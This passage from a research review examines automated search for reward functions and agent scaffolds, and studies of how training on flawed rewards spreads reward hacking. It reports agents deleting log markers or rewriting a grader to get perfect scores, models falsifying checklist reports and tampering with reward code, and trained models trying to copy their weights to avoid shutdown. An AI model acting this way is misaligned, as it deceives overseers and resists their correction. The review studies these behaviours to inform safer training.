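An evaluator can check only finitely many sizes. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A program could similarly pass 40 tests and fail the next. For this reason, *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to three problems, treats the evolved constructions as conjectures or sketches of proofs. Mathematicians have to design an evaluator that measures the right property, work out the general pattern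 from the code, and prove that it holds for every size.

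## Tests of selected reward functions and agent designs in new environments

Scoring a bin-packing heuristic takes little time, but scoring a reward function takes a whole training run, and scoring an agent scaffold can take hundreds of model calls. Developers can therefore measure each candidate only a few times, which gives luck more influence over which one they select. Testing in a new environment takes even more time. For a reward function, that environment may be a real robot or a different set of questions. For a scaffold, it may be new tasks, another benchmark or a different language model inside the same scaffold.

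### Eureka: reward functions as candidates

A robot's policy is the program that reads the robot's state and chooses its next movement. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to collect more reward, which a function calculates at every moment. Rewarding only the desired result, such as an open drawer, usually works poorly because an untrained robot almost never achieves it. Engineers therefore manually write functions that give reward more often, for example as the robot's hand approaches the handle.

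Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4 to write these functions. Their search works as follows:

1. The model receives a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning program trains a separate policy on each function.
3. The simulator measures how well each policy does the task, for example how often the drawer opens.
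4. The model receives the best function and a summary of how its components changed during training, and writes 16 new ones.
5. After five rounds, the search returns the function whose policy did the task best.

The invented example below shows why step 3 uses a separate measure of success.

| Reward function | What the trained robot does | Average reward | Drawers opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: closeness of the hand to the handle | Rests its hand on the handle | 9.1 | 0% |
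| B: closeness, plus how far the drawer is open | Opens the drawer | 7.4 | 80% |
| C: closeness, plus the speed of the drawer | Shakes the drawer back and forth | 12.0 | 15% |

The policies trained on A and C collect a lot of reward without doing the task. The search still chooses B because it compares the functions by the share of drawers their policies open. This comparison protects the search against flawed reward functions, but not against flaws in the measure of success or the simulator's physics.

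Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. These tasks are enough to show that the method works across different robots and movements. However, they trained and tested each final policy on the same simulated task they had used to select its reward, so the 83% does not measure how well a selected reward works anywhere else.

### DrEureka: from simulation to real robots

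A policy can do well in simulation by relying on details that the simulator gets wrong, such as the friction of the floor or the strength of the motors. Engineers reduce this risk by training in many versions of the simulator with randomly varied physics. They have to choose the ranges carefully, because too little variation leaves the policy fragile and too much makes the task impossible to learn.

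*DrEureka* (2024), by many of the same researchers, automates this choice too. The language model, instructed to encourage safe movement, first writes reward functions. The program then tests a trained policy under altered physics to find the limits within which the policy still works. The language model uses these limits to propose ranges for the random variation, and a final round of training produces policies for the real robot.

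On a four-legged robot, these policies walked 34% faster and 20% farther than a policy trained with human-designed rewards and physics ranges. The researchers also tested a robot hand that turns a cube. These tests took place in a new environment, because the search selected the reward in simulation. But they cover only a few robots and tasks, so they show that transfer is possible but not how often it succeeds. They also test the reward and the physics ranges together, and the reward might not have transferred without suitable ranges.

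### R²E: a longer memory for the search

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *R²E* that each round of Eureka's search builds only on the best function from the round before, so a bad round can lose a better function found earlier. Their method keeps the five best functions from the whole search. Both methods generate 16 candidates a round for five rounds, or 80 in total.

After an unrestricted first round, R²E uses three prompts: "Explorer" for reward terms unlike those in two of the stored functions, "Guardian" for cautious repairs to the best stored function, and "Evolver" for a combination of two. The second round produces 12 candidates with Explorer and 2 with each of the other prompts. The last round drops Explorer and produces 8 with each of the others. On a robot-hand task, Explorer functions scored 4.9 on average, compared with 18.8 for Guardian functions. Removing any of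 the three prompts made the final result worse on both tasks where the researchers tried it.

Chang and colleagues tested R²E on 14 simulated tasks and report that it had the best average result on every one. For six of these tasks, they give a combined score, where 0 matches the performance of a policy trained only on success and 1 matches that of a policy trained with the expert's reward. R²E scored 2.49 and their rerun of Eureka scored 1.46. Most of this difference comes from one task, opening a cabinet, where the expert's reward did so badly that R²E scored over 8. Without that task, the averages are 1.36 for R²E and 1.13 for Eureka.

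At the end of each search, the researchers trained new policies on the winning function with five random seeds, a useful check because a function may win through one lucky training run. But five runs are too few to separate methods with similar scores. On a task with another robot hand, R²E scored 8.96 (standard deviation 1.42) and the next-best method scored 8.16 (standard deviation 1.66). Using several seeds also shows only how much results vary between training runs. A second search might find a better or worse function, as the comparisons of evolutionary methods over 40 runs showed.

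On a task in which two robot hands handle a pen, the success rate rose with more search, from 39% after one round to 65% after three, 90% after five and 92% after seven. The results show no sign of over-optimisation, as one would expect when the search selects for the same success rate that the researchers report. They tested every selected function on the task it was selected for, so the results don't measure transfer to another simulator or a real robot.

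### Fifty rewards for mathematical reasoning

Reward functions can also train language models. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) searched for functions that improve a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K. In each of five rounds, another model, Kimi K2, wrote ten functions. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the Llama model for 500 steps on each function plus three basic rewards for correct answers and the requested format. They then ranked the functions and included the ranking in Kimi K2's next prompt.

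The model trained with only the basic rewards answered 43.8% of the test questions correctly. Adding the best new function raised this to 64.9%, and adding a set of five raised it to 66.0%. Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the functions by F1, which combines precision and recall. Under their scoring rules, F1 equals 2a/(1 + a), where a is accuracy, so ranking by accuracy would give the same order.

The researchers trained the models on separate questions, but used the same 1,319 test questions to rank all 50 functions and to report the winners' accuracy, which probably inflated the reported figures. With this many questions, measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, and repeated training runs differed by about 1.7 points. Given this variation, if all 50 functions were equally good, the winner would score about five points above its true accuracy.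 This is far less than the gain of 21 points, so the improvement on GSM8K is probably real. When the researchers retrained the model on the best set of five with two new seeds, it scored 65.2% and 62.7%, slightly below the original 66.0%.

Some of the gain may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Strict scoring marks an answer wrong if it lacks the right tags. With a set of three new functions, accuracy was 58.5% under strict scoring but 67.7% under scoring that accepted a number anywhere in the output. With the best set of five, the two figures were much closer, at 66.0% and 67.3%. The larger set therefore mostly taught the model to use the tags more reliably than the set of three did. The model trained on the basic rewards alone may also have lost points for missing tags.

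The best single function gives three points if the reasoning has at least three lines, and doesn't check the answer. A model could earn these points by padding. Ahmadi and colleagues found that correct answers had more lines of reasoning than wrong ones (6.5 compared with 5.5), and that more of these lines contained arithmetic. This rules out the crudest padding, but it doesn't show that the reward improved the reasoning, because easier questions could produce the same pattern.

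Other reward functions were based on sensible ideas but led to low accuracy. One penalised the model for writing the correct answer anywhere in its reasoning, to stop it from copying the answer there. The model learned to avoid the right number while reasoning and then guess, and its accuracy fell to 5.5%. Another gave a large bonus for correct answers with at most 30 words of reasoning. The model stopped reasoning almost entirely and got 3.0% right.

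The function with the bonus for short reasoning also spoiled the main control experiment. To show that selection mattered, the researchers trained a model on five functions drawn at random from the 50, and its accuracy was 2.4%. They conclude that ranked feedback produces the gain, but their random set included this function, which only one such draw in ten would include. Measuring the benefit of selection would require several random sets, and measuring the benefit of feedback would require a search without the ranking in its prompts.

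Ahmadi and colleagues write that the same method transfers to code generation and scientific problems, but they leave tests on other benchmarks to future work. Some of the reward functions would need rewriting for those tests because they look for particular tags and numerical answers. So far, the results cover only one small model on one set of school mathematics problems.

### Searching for agent scaffolds

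A scaffold may sample several answers from the language model and take a vote, use one call to criticise the output of another, or run code and return the errors to the model. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had a language model write new scaffolds as programs. The search begins with an archive of known designs. The model reads the designs and their scores, writes a new design, and corrects it if it fails to run. The search program then tests the new design on validation questions and adds it to the archive.

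Hu and colleagues found that scaffolds selected with one language model often still worked well with others. Scaffolds selected on multilingual mathematics problems beat hand-designed ones by 25.9 percentage points on GSM8K and by 13.2 points on a harder version of it. A 25.9-point difference would be unlikely to arise by chance even in a test with only 100 questions, but a 13.2-point difference would need a somewhat larger test to be as convincing. The new problems were still mathematical word problems, so these gains are evidence of transfer to similar tasks.

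The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, is a coding agent that edits its own scaffold. The search program picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent receives records of its failed attempts, proposes a change and rewrites its own code. The new version enters the archive if it can still edit code.

The success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on software issues from SWE-bench, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The selected scaffold also improved results with language models that the search had not used, and the one selected on SWE-bench improved results on Polyglot. The transfer to Polyglot is more informative about new tasks, because changing the language model on the same benchmark only tests whether a scaffold depends on one model's behaviour.

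The Darwin Gödel Machine also produced a case of reward hacking. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked agents to fix a fault in which the model claimed to have used tools when it had not. The scorer detected these false claims using special markers in the agent's logs. One agent removed the markers and got a perfect score without fixing the fault.

### Scaffolds chosen on thirty problems

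Gideoni and colleagues found that simple baselines did well on mathematical bounds, and also tested them on scaffolds. They compared ADAS and ShinkaEvolve with independent sampling, in which a model wrote 50 scaffolds. Each scaffold could call GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, up to ten times per question. They scored each scaffold by running it three times on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, then tested the highest-scoring ones on the 30 problems from 2025.

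All three search methods lost more than ten percentage points between the two years. A majority vote over five or ten answers, which involved no search, lost only about five points, and it probably lost those because the 2025 problems were harder. On the 2025 problems, the vote beat every scaffold that the searches had selected.

Luck in the scoring can explain most of the extra loss. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that each question would need about 60 runs to reduce the standard deviation of the accuracy to half a point. With three runs, it would be about 2.2 points. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then appear about five points better than it was, which is close to the extra loss they observed. As expected, the winning scaffolds were less accurate when the researchers ran them ten times on the 2024 problems than the search had recorded.

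With the same extra runs, independent sampling also no longer seemed to be the best of the three search methods. After ten runs, the chance that a ShinkaEvolve scaffold would beat it in a single run was 49%.

Scoring every scaffold 60 times would be too expensive, since a single evaluation typically costs $1 to $10. Gideoni and colleagues instead suggest scoring all the scaffolds roughly, then rescoring the best fifth more carefully. They also recommend comparing scaffolds by how often each wins, because averages can mislead. For example, a scaffold that scores 12% in nine runs out of ten and 100% in the other has a higher average than one that always scores 20%, but usually loses to it.

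With both changes, independent sampling found a scaffold that beat all the earlier ones on the 2025 problems and did about as well as a vote over ten answers. So better scoring helped more than a better search method did, but the search found no scaffold clearly better than voting with the same number of calls.

The experiment is strong evidence that 90 noisy measurements are too few to choose among 50 scaffolds, but weaker evidence that scaffold search fails in general. It used one small model on one kind of problem, where voting already works well because every answer is a single number. The test also had only 30 different problems. Running each one ten times reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but not the chance that these problems happen to suit one scaffold better than another.

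### A perfect score for insecure code

*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for scaffolds that write code that works and resists attack. The researchers used SecRepoBench, where an agent fills in missing code in real C and C++ projects. One set of tests checks that the program works, and a real exploit is run to check that an attacker can't use a known weakness. The search used 30 tasks, and the researchers held out 30 more with the same types of bug and 30 with different types.

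In one variant, the model that edited the scaffold could read the raw error messages from the grader. The search accepted any new version that passed at least as many functional tests as its parent. On the 30 search tasks, this variant scored 100% for code that was both working and secure, compared with 46.7% for the starting scaffold. But when the researchers read the winning agent's output, they found that the agent had learned to pass the tests without removing the security weaknesses from its code.

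This happened even though the agent could not change the tests. Yu and colleagues ran it in an isolated container and restored the grading files after every edit. In another experiment they removed these protections, and the agent rewrote the grading program to report 100% on every measure.

When they ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's published code on the same tasks, several of the resulting scaffolds had the search tasks' bug types written into them. One treated every bug as a read past the end of a block of memory during text decoding. Another tried a fixed series of repairs for writes past the end of a block. Such scaffolds work on tasks with those bugs but are useless on most others.

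The table shows the percentage of tasks for which the code both worked and was secure. Meta-Harness is another search method that summarises past results and rewrites the whole scaffold.

| Scaffold | Search tasks | New tasks, same bug types | New tasks, other bug types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 46.7 | 50.0 | 36.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 53.3 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 60.0 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
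| Harmony Harness | 76.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 |

In a set of 30 tasks, each task is worth 3.3 percentage points. The Darwin Gödel Machine solved four more of the tasks used in the search than the starting scaffold did, one more of the new tasks with the same bug types, and one fewer of the new tasks with other bug types. The gain did not carry over to the new tasks, but a difference of one task doesn't show that the search did harm. Even the gain of four tasks could be due to luck, since the search had picked the best of many versions. The bug types written into the code are better evidence of overfitting than the scores.

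Yu and colleagues describe their figures as averages of three runs. But every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 30, which would be unusual if the runs had differed. It is safest to treat each percentage as the result of a single test on 30 tasks.

### How Harmony Harness tries to avoid overfitting

Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Harmony Harness search keeps separate scores for working code and for security, and stores several scaffolds that suit different balances between them. For a given balance, it weights how far each score falls below the best so far, and selects the scaffold whose larger weighted gap is smallest. Suppose the best scores so far are 80% for working code and 90% for security, and the two are weighted equally. A scaffold that scores 79% and 74% has a higher total than one that scores 71% and 80%, but its largest gap is 16 points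 and the second's is only 10, so the search keeps the second.

Second, the search stores general improvements separately from those that apply to one benchmark. Before each edit, a model decides whether an agent could discover the relevant fact while working. If so, the edit must be general. For example, a rule to run the compiler and read its errors is general, but a convention of SecRepoBench's grader applies only to that benchmark. Another operation looks for facts about the benchmark in the general part, and either moves them or replaces them with steps that find them at run time.

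The resulting scaffold succeeded on 46 of the 60 new tasks in SecRepoBench and the starting scaffold on 26, a difference too large to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker on BaxBench, where agents write complete web applications. The researchers ran a separate search there, and on the 28 tasks least like those used in it, success rose from 42.9% to 53.6%, a gain of only three tasks.

Testing each scaffold on the other benchmark is a stricter check, because only its general part carries over. The scaffold selected on BaxBench raised success on SecRepoBench from 46.7% to 70.0% (seven more tasks out of 30), and the one selected on SecRepoBench raised success on BaxBench from 42.9% to 57.1% (four more out of 28). Neither gain is convincing alone, but together they make some transfer likely. Scaffolds from Meta-Harness did worse than the starting scaffold in both directions, by three tasks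 and one task, which is too little to establish harm.

The largest test used CWEval, a set of 357 short programming tasks in five languages. The scaffold selected on BaxBench produced working and secure code on 87.4% of them, compared with 73.1% for Claude Code answering in one attempt. The sample is large enough to support a gain of this size, and the gain appeared in every language, including C and C++, which BaxBench does not use. However, the search began from a different scaffold, so some of the 14 points may come from features that scaffold already had. The share of programs that worked, secure or not, fell from 91.9% to 89.9%.

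### Small gains across other models

*SelfSearch* (2026) offers more favourable evidence of transfer between models. Its scaffolds raised other models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 software issues, by 1.7 to 4.2 percentage points, or about 8 to 21 more issues solved.

Whether a gain of this size could be luck depends on how often the two scaffolds give different results. Suppose that on 75 of the 500 issues, one scaffold succeeds and the other fails. If the scaffolds were equally good, the difference between their totals would have a standard deviation of about nine issues, or 1.7 percentage points. A gain of 1.7 points for one model could then easily be chance, while a gain of 4.2 points probably would not be. Gains for several models are stronger evidence than a gain for one, but weaker than the same number of independent tests would provide, because all the models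 work on the same issues. A scaffold that happens to suit those issues could help every model on them without helping on other software.

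## Experiments that train a model on selected outputs

Best-of-n selection affects only the response to the current prompt. Fine-tuning the model on the selected outputs also changes its answers to prompts that the scorer never sees. Researchers have tested how widely these changes generalise, mostly by training models with deliberately flawed rewards and then checking whether they exploit flaws in other tasks or behave badly in other ways. Some experiments fine-tune a model on its own selected samples or on another model's demonstrations, while others use reinforcement learning.

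### How expert iteration works

Expert iteration repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several outputs for each prompt in a training set.
2. A scorer rates them, and the developer keeps the best output for each prompt, or every output above a threshold.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the kept outputs, which makes similar outputs more likely.
4. The fine-tuned model writes the outputs for the next round.

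Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its samples and the scorer always ranks right answers above wrong ones. The best of five samples is then right 67% of the time. If fine-tuning on the selected answers makes the model produce right answers at that same rate, a single sample will be right 67% of the time, and the best of five in the next round will be right 99.6% of the time.

Flaws spread in the same way. Suppose 2% of samples exploit the scorer, an exploit always scores highest, and each round of training makes the model exactly match the distribution of outputs selected by best-of-5. The share of exploits then rises to 10% after one round, 40% after two and 92% after three. Under these assumptions, three rounds of best-of-5 have the same effect as one round of best-of-125. Real fine-tuning matches the selected outputs less exactly, but an exploit that is too rare to matter in one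 choice among five can still become common after a few rounds.

Developers first used the method to improve reasoning. STaR (2022) fine-tuned a model on its own explanations that ended in the right answer, and gave the model the answer as a hint for questions it had missed. ReST-EM (2023) used a similar loop on mathematics and programming problems.

In both cases the training data included the reasoning as well as the answer. If a selected output has 200 tokens of reasoning and 20 tokens of answer, fine-tuning raises the probability of all 220, even if the scorer checked only the answer. The model may therefore learn habits of reasoning that carry over to other tasks, including useful ones, such as checking each calculation, and undesirable ones, such as guessing what the scorer will reward.

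### Flawed rewards for GPT-3.5 Turbo

In 2024, researchers tested whether expert iteration on flawed rewards leads to reward hacking elsewhere. They first taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, to reason in a scratchpad that the scorer did not see. They then ran 15 rounds of expert iteration with best-of-5 sampling. Each round used 100 prompts from each of four datasets, all with rewards that favoured bad behaviour. One dataset rewarded the model for agreeing with the user's stated opinion.

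The researchers tested the model on four other datasets, which offered more serious opportunities for reward hacking. On average, it hacked 2.6 times as often as before training. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on a dataset about handling email to 19 points on one about choosing between pieces of code.

After training, the model also reasoned more often in its scratchpad about what its conversation partner believed and how someone would evaluate its answer. The researchers measured this by having GPT-4 Turbo label scratchpad samples from before and after training. Such reasoning helps a model score well under many flawed rewards, which could explain the transfer, but the researchers did not test this explanation by removing such reasoning from the training data.

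In a related experiment, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of reward hacking written by another model, or put such examples in its prompt. Depending on the setting, hacking on new datasets was 1.3 to 2 times as common as in the best comparison model. Training on honest examples also increased hacking in most settings, perhaps because almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. The 2.6-fold increase was measured only against the same model before training, so some of it may also be a general effect of fine-tuning.

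The researchers were unsure how well their results applied to real training. At least half of the training prompts in every experiment allowed hacking, far more than in ordinary training, and the tasks were simple multiple-choice questions. The lead researcher later wrote that he was very uncertain how important the effect would be in practice, and that he would worry less if larger models showed it less. He had tried to repeat the work with GPT-4, but usage limits prevented expert iteration. The one test he completed, with examples in the prompt, gave results similar to those for GPT-3.5.

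### Repeated attempts with feedback

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) built on a study by Denison and colleagues. They report that Denison's team trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious dishonesty, starting with flattery and agreement with the user. The team then tested the models on a task that was not used in training, which gave them access to a mock copy of the code that calculated their reward. Some of the models changed that code.

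Denison and colleagues suspected that a model would rarely discover the worst behaviours by itself. McKee-Reid and colleagues tested this by letting models try a task several times within one context. After each failure, they showed the model its reward and asked it to reflect on how to do better. In one task, the model had to report whether a checklist was complete. The checklist was incomplete, but the model could earn a high reward only by reporting that it was complete.

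Without any training, GPT-4o-mini eventually gave the false report in 2% of these series of attempts, and stronger models did so in up to 97%. GPT-4o-mini had never done so in about 10,000 independent attempts, so its rate per attempt is probably below 0.03%. At that rate, ten independent attempts would include a false report less than 0.3% of the time. The feedback therefore helped the model find the exploit, beyond giving it more chances.

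The researchers then used both kinds of sampling to produce training data for GPT-4o-mini, with the same budget of output tokens. For each task, they kept the outputs that reached the reward threshold, fine-tuned the model on them and moved to the next task. They stopped if a task produced fewer than ten such outputs. The table shows how many training examples each of three runs produced.

| Task | Single attempts | Up to five attempts with feedback |
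|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user's philosophical views | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Overrating the user's poems | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
| Checklist, first version | Too few, too few, 19 | 12, 45, 5 |
| Checklist, second version | Not reached, not reached, 342 | 78, 144, not reached |

Single attempts produced more examples of the easy behaviour, because each used fewer tokens, but repeated attempts more often produced enough examples of the harder behaviours. In two of the three runs with feedback, the trained model sometimes tampered with its reward in the final test, where it had only one attempt and no feedback. No model trained on single attempts did so.

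This is evidence that feedback helps a model find rare exploits and that training can make them part of its ordinary behaviour. It is weaker evidence that data from repeated attempts generalises further, because only one run with single attempts and two with feedback completed the training tasks, and tampering was very rare even in the two with feedback. The tasks also rewarded only hacks, so every selected example was a hack. McKee-Reid and colleagues note that Denison and colleagues got similar results in a version that also rewarded ordinary good behaviour.

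The model's reasoning was often less clearly deceptive than its answers suggest. In some cases it tried to finish the remaining checklist items, although according to the prompt it was too late.

### Correct answers that increased hacking

Even if a perfect scorer keeps every hack out of the training data, training may still increase hacking if the selected reasoning discusses hacks. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) reports an experiment in which hacking increased although every selected answer was honest.

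The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with a few tests, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, a program had to treat the wrong test as a special case. A system prompt encouraged the model to do this, and it did so 28% of the time. The researchers drew ten outputs per problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining hacks, partly by hand, which left 146 examples. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples with the encouraging system prompt deleted.

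On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the researchers kept the encouraging prompt in the training data, hacking fell, so the increase depended on removing the prompt. Ordinary expert iteration trains on the same prompts it samples from, so it would not necessarily cause this increase. But developers sometimes sample with a special prompt and then train without it, so that the model behaves as if the prompt were always there.

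The reasoning in the examples probably explains this. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test expected 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a special case to get around the error, then wrote a correct program. Fine-tuning on this output rewards the correct program, but it also makes the model more likely to consider special cases without being prompted to.

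The effect could instead have come from hidden statistical traces of the original prompt, which models can sometimes pick up from the outputs of a closely related model. To check, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often before this training. But in every model, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it, so hidden traces specific to GPT-4o-mini cannot explain the whole effect. A more direct test would be to train on the answers without the reasoning, which the researchers agreed would be valuable but had not done.

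They think this mechanism is almost certainly not why current commercial models hack their rewards. It matters for selection because, even if a scorer judges every answer correctly, training on the selected outputs can still teach the model unwanted reasoning. A developer could also reject outputs with suspicious reasoning, but the model might then learn to act on its intentions without stating them in its reasoning.

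### Training on demonstrations of hacking

Training a model on demonstrations of reward hacking lets researchers study a model that has learned to hack without waiting for it to find the hacks itself. These experiments show what a model may learn from such outputs, but not how often selecting outputs by reward would produce them.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues collected 1,073 short dialogues written by GPT-4o. In each, a user sets a task and describes how they will grade it, and the assistant gives a poor answer that scores well. For example, if the user will check an email for polite phrases, the assistant might write an email that contains little else. The dialogues covered 35 harmless kinds of task, and a filter removed lies and dangerous advice.

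Models fine-tuned on these dialogues exploited new kinds of grading. When they could choose their grader, they preferred one likely to overlook poor work, and when they wrote their own reward functions, they tended to give themselves the maximum score. A trained model also tried to cheat in 94% of chess games played through a computer terminal, which required several steps unlike anything in the training data.

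GPT-4.1 also changed in ways unrelated to grading. It sometimes gave users harmful advice, praised the idea of AI ruling people, and tried to copy its own weights when told it would be shut down. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour causes harmful behaviour in unrelated situations. Earlier work had produced it by training models to write insecure code. Models trained on the reward-hacking dialogues generally gave fewer harmful answers than the insecure-code models, but were more likely to try to avoid shutdown.

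Training GPT-4.1 on the full variety of tasks caused emergent misalignment, but training it only on the coding examples did not. Both hacking and misalignment still appeared when Taylor and colleagues heavily diluted the examples with ordinary dialogues. This partly answers the objection that real training data contain far fewer hacks, although the hacks in their data were also much easier than those in real coding work.

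Models also differ in how readily they apply a learned hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on some exploits of program checkers and testing them on others. Qwen models exploited the new checkers more often only when explicitly asked to hack, while OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models did so even when not asked.

### Reinforcement learning on flawed coding tasks

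Expert iteration trains only on the highest-scoring outputs, while reinforcement learning also uses the low-scoring ones. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of outputs for each prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Once every output in the group uses the same successful reward hack, the scores are equal and the model stops learning from that prompt.

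In 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack in its production coding environments became broadly misaligned. The models knew about the hacks in advance, either from their prompts or from synthetic documents (artificial articles and blog posts added to the training data). *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) describes the misalignment as strong and consistent across all of Anthropic's tests. The models sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their trainers' aims.

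Outside researchers could not repeat the study exactly because Anthropic's models and training environments are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reproduced the design at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. They trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS on programming problems whose scoring had three known flaws. All four models learned to exploit the flaws when the prompt described them, even though the prompt also asked the models not to. When the models had learned about the flaws only from synthetic documents, only the Olmo models exploited them.

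The resulting misalignment was inconsistent, and most of it came from one test. In that test, the model works as a trading assistant and can expand its own role by falsely accusing a human colleague of breaking the rules. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses for the Olmo models trained on synthetic documents. The last column is derived from the other results Golechha and colleagues report.

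| Model and run | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8 | 65.0 | 2.4 |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0 | 39.0 | 4.2 |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3 | 25.0 | 2.5 |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7 | 15.0 | 3.8 |

Some of this misalignment did not come from reward hacking. The synthetic documents made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. Olmo 7B also became slightly more misaligned after the same training with the flaws removed, so the increase due to hacking is less certain for that model.

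### Hacking without broader misalignment

Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wide range of coding environments that required many different exploits, without giving the models any documents or hints about hacks. Both models still found hacks. They also hacked more often in new environments, including some unlike those used in training, but the transfer was uneven. The models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped, even when a little more exploration would have revealed another.

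The trained models scored close to zero on all but one of Anthropic's six misalignment tests. Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed the remaining test, but it had also done so before training. Conversations with the models and an automated audit of GPT-OSS 120B showed no significant change.

They then tried to cause misalignment deliberately. Partway through training, they added a prompt that described hacking as evil and forbade it. They expected that a model rewarded for hacking anyway would learn to see itself as bad. Hacking dropped briefly and then returned, and the misalignment scores barely changed.

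Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that their models learned a collection of tricks instead of a general drive for reward or a malicious character. They consider several reasons:

- The models might resist emergent misalignment. This is unlikely to be the main reason, since both became misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on bad demonstrations.
- Synthetic documents might teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait that belongs to a malicious character. Their models had no such documents.
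- A wide variety of hacks might teach separate strategies, while a few repeated hacks teach a general identity. Taylor and colleagues, however, needed varied tasks to produce misalignment, though they varied the subject as well as the exploit and used demonstrations.
- The training might have been too short or poorly tuned, especially for Kimi K2.5.

A later experiment shows that misalignment can rise as a model learns to hack, even if the model is given no special documents. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B with GRPO on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, using a prompt that contained hints about the available hacks. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, and it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to. Jose and Stastny repeated the training five times, so one unusual run is unlikely to explain the result.

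The hints may still matter, because they present the exploits to the model as hacks from the beginning. Training one model in the same environments with and without hints would test this directly. The existing studies differ in too many other ways to settle the question. On present evidence, reinforcement learning on flawed rewards reliably increases hacking on similar tasks, but whether it also causes broader misalignment depends on the model and the training setup.

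### How closely the experiments resemble ordinary training

Many of these experiments make hacking unusually easy, for example because some training tasks reward only dishonest outputs and some prompts name the exploits. This makes a rare event practical to study, but the resulting rates can't be used to estimate how often hacking would happen in commercial training. Anthropic's study used more realistic environments, but its models also had information about the hacks.

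*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of behaviours that could make AI systems hard to control. It checks whether each study measured the intended behaviour, covered its full range and applied outside the experiment. It rates the evidence on reward hacking as "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality, not of the probability of harm. Two studies found that models generalised from simple exploits to tampering with their reward, but only rarely, and nobody had confirmed that this happens under natural conditions.

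The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it excludes the 2026 replications. Uuk and colleagues warn that striking positive results attract more attention than null results, which probably biased their choice of studies. Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment is valuable for this reason, because it found no misalignment.

The age of the models could bias the results in either direction. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not carry out some of the more sophisticated hacks the researchers tried to include, even when explicitly asked to. McKee-Reid and colleagues found that stronger models discovered exploits more often and after fewer attempts. But the ability to find a hack is different from the tendency to generalise from it, and no study here measured that tendency across models of increasing strength trained in the same way.

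### Inoculation prompting

Yudelson and Ivanov report that three remedies Anthropic tested worked: preventing the hacking, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, and omits the instruction when people use the model. The model can then learn to hack because the instruction allows it, so it has less reason to learn to hack in general.

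In the experiment with perfect labels, the model wrote its outputs under a prompt that encouraged hacking and then trained on them without that prompt, so hacking became part of its ordinary behaviour. Inoculation does the opposite, including the encouragement in the prompt during training and leaving it out when the model is used.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested the method on two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which solved arithmetic puzzles in an environment with a loophole. During training, an added sentence pointed to the loophole, and both models exploited it almost every time. When the researchers removed the sentence for the test, hacking almost disappeared. The result is clear but covers only two small models and one simple loophole.

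In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the added instruction described hacking as acceptable in this case. The model still learned to hack, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues also tried inoculation, and the prompt that asked the model to hack gave the highest average misalignment. They agreed in a later discussion that the low rates and wide margins of error made these results hard to interpret, so the results are not strong evidence against inoculation.

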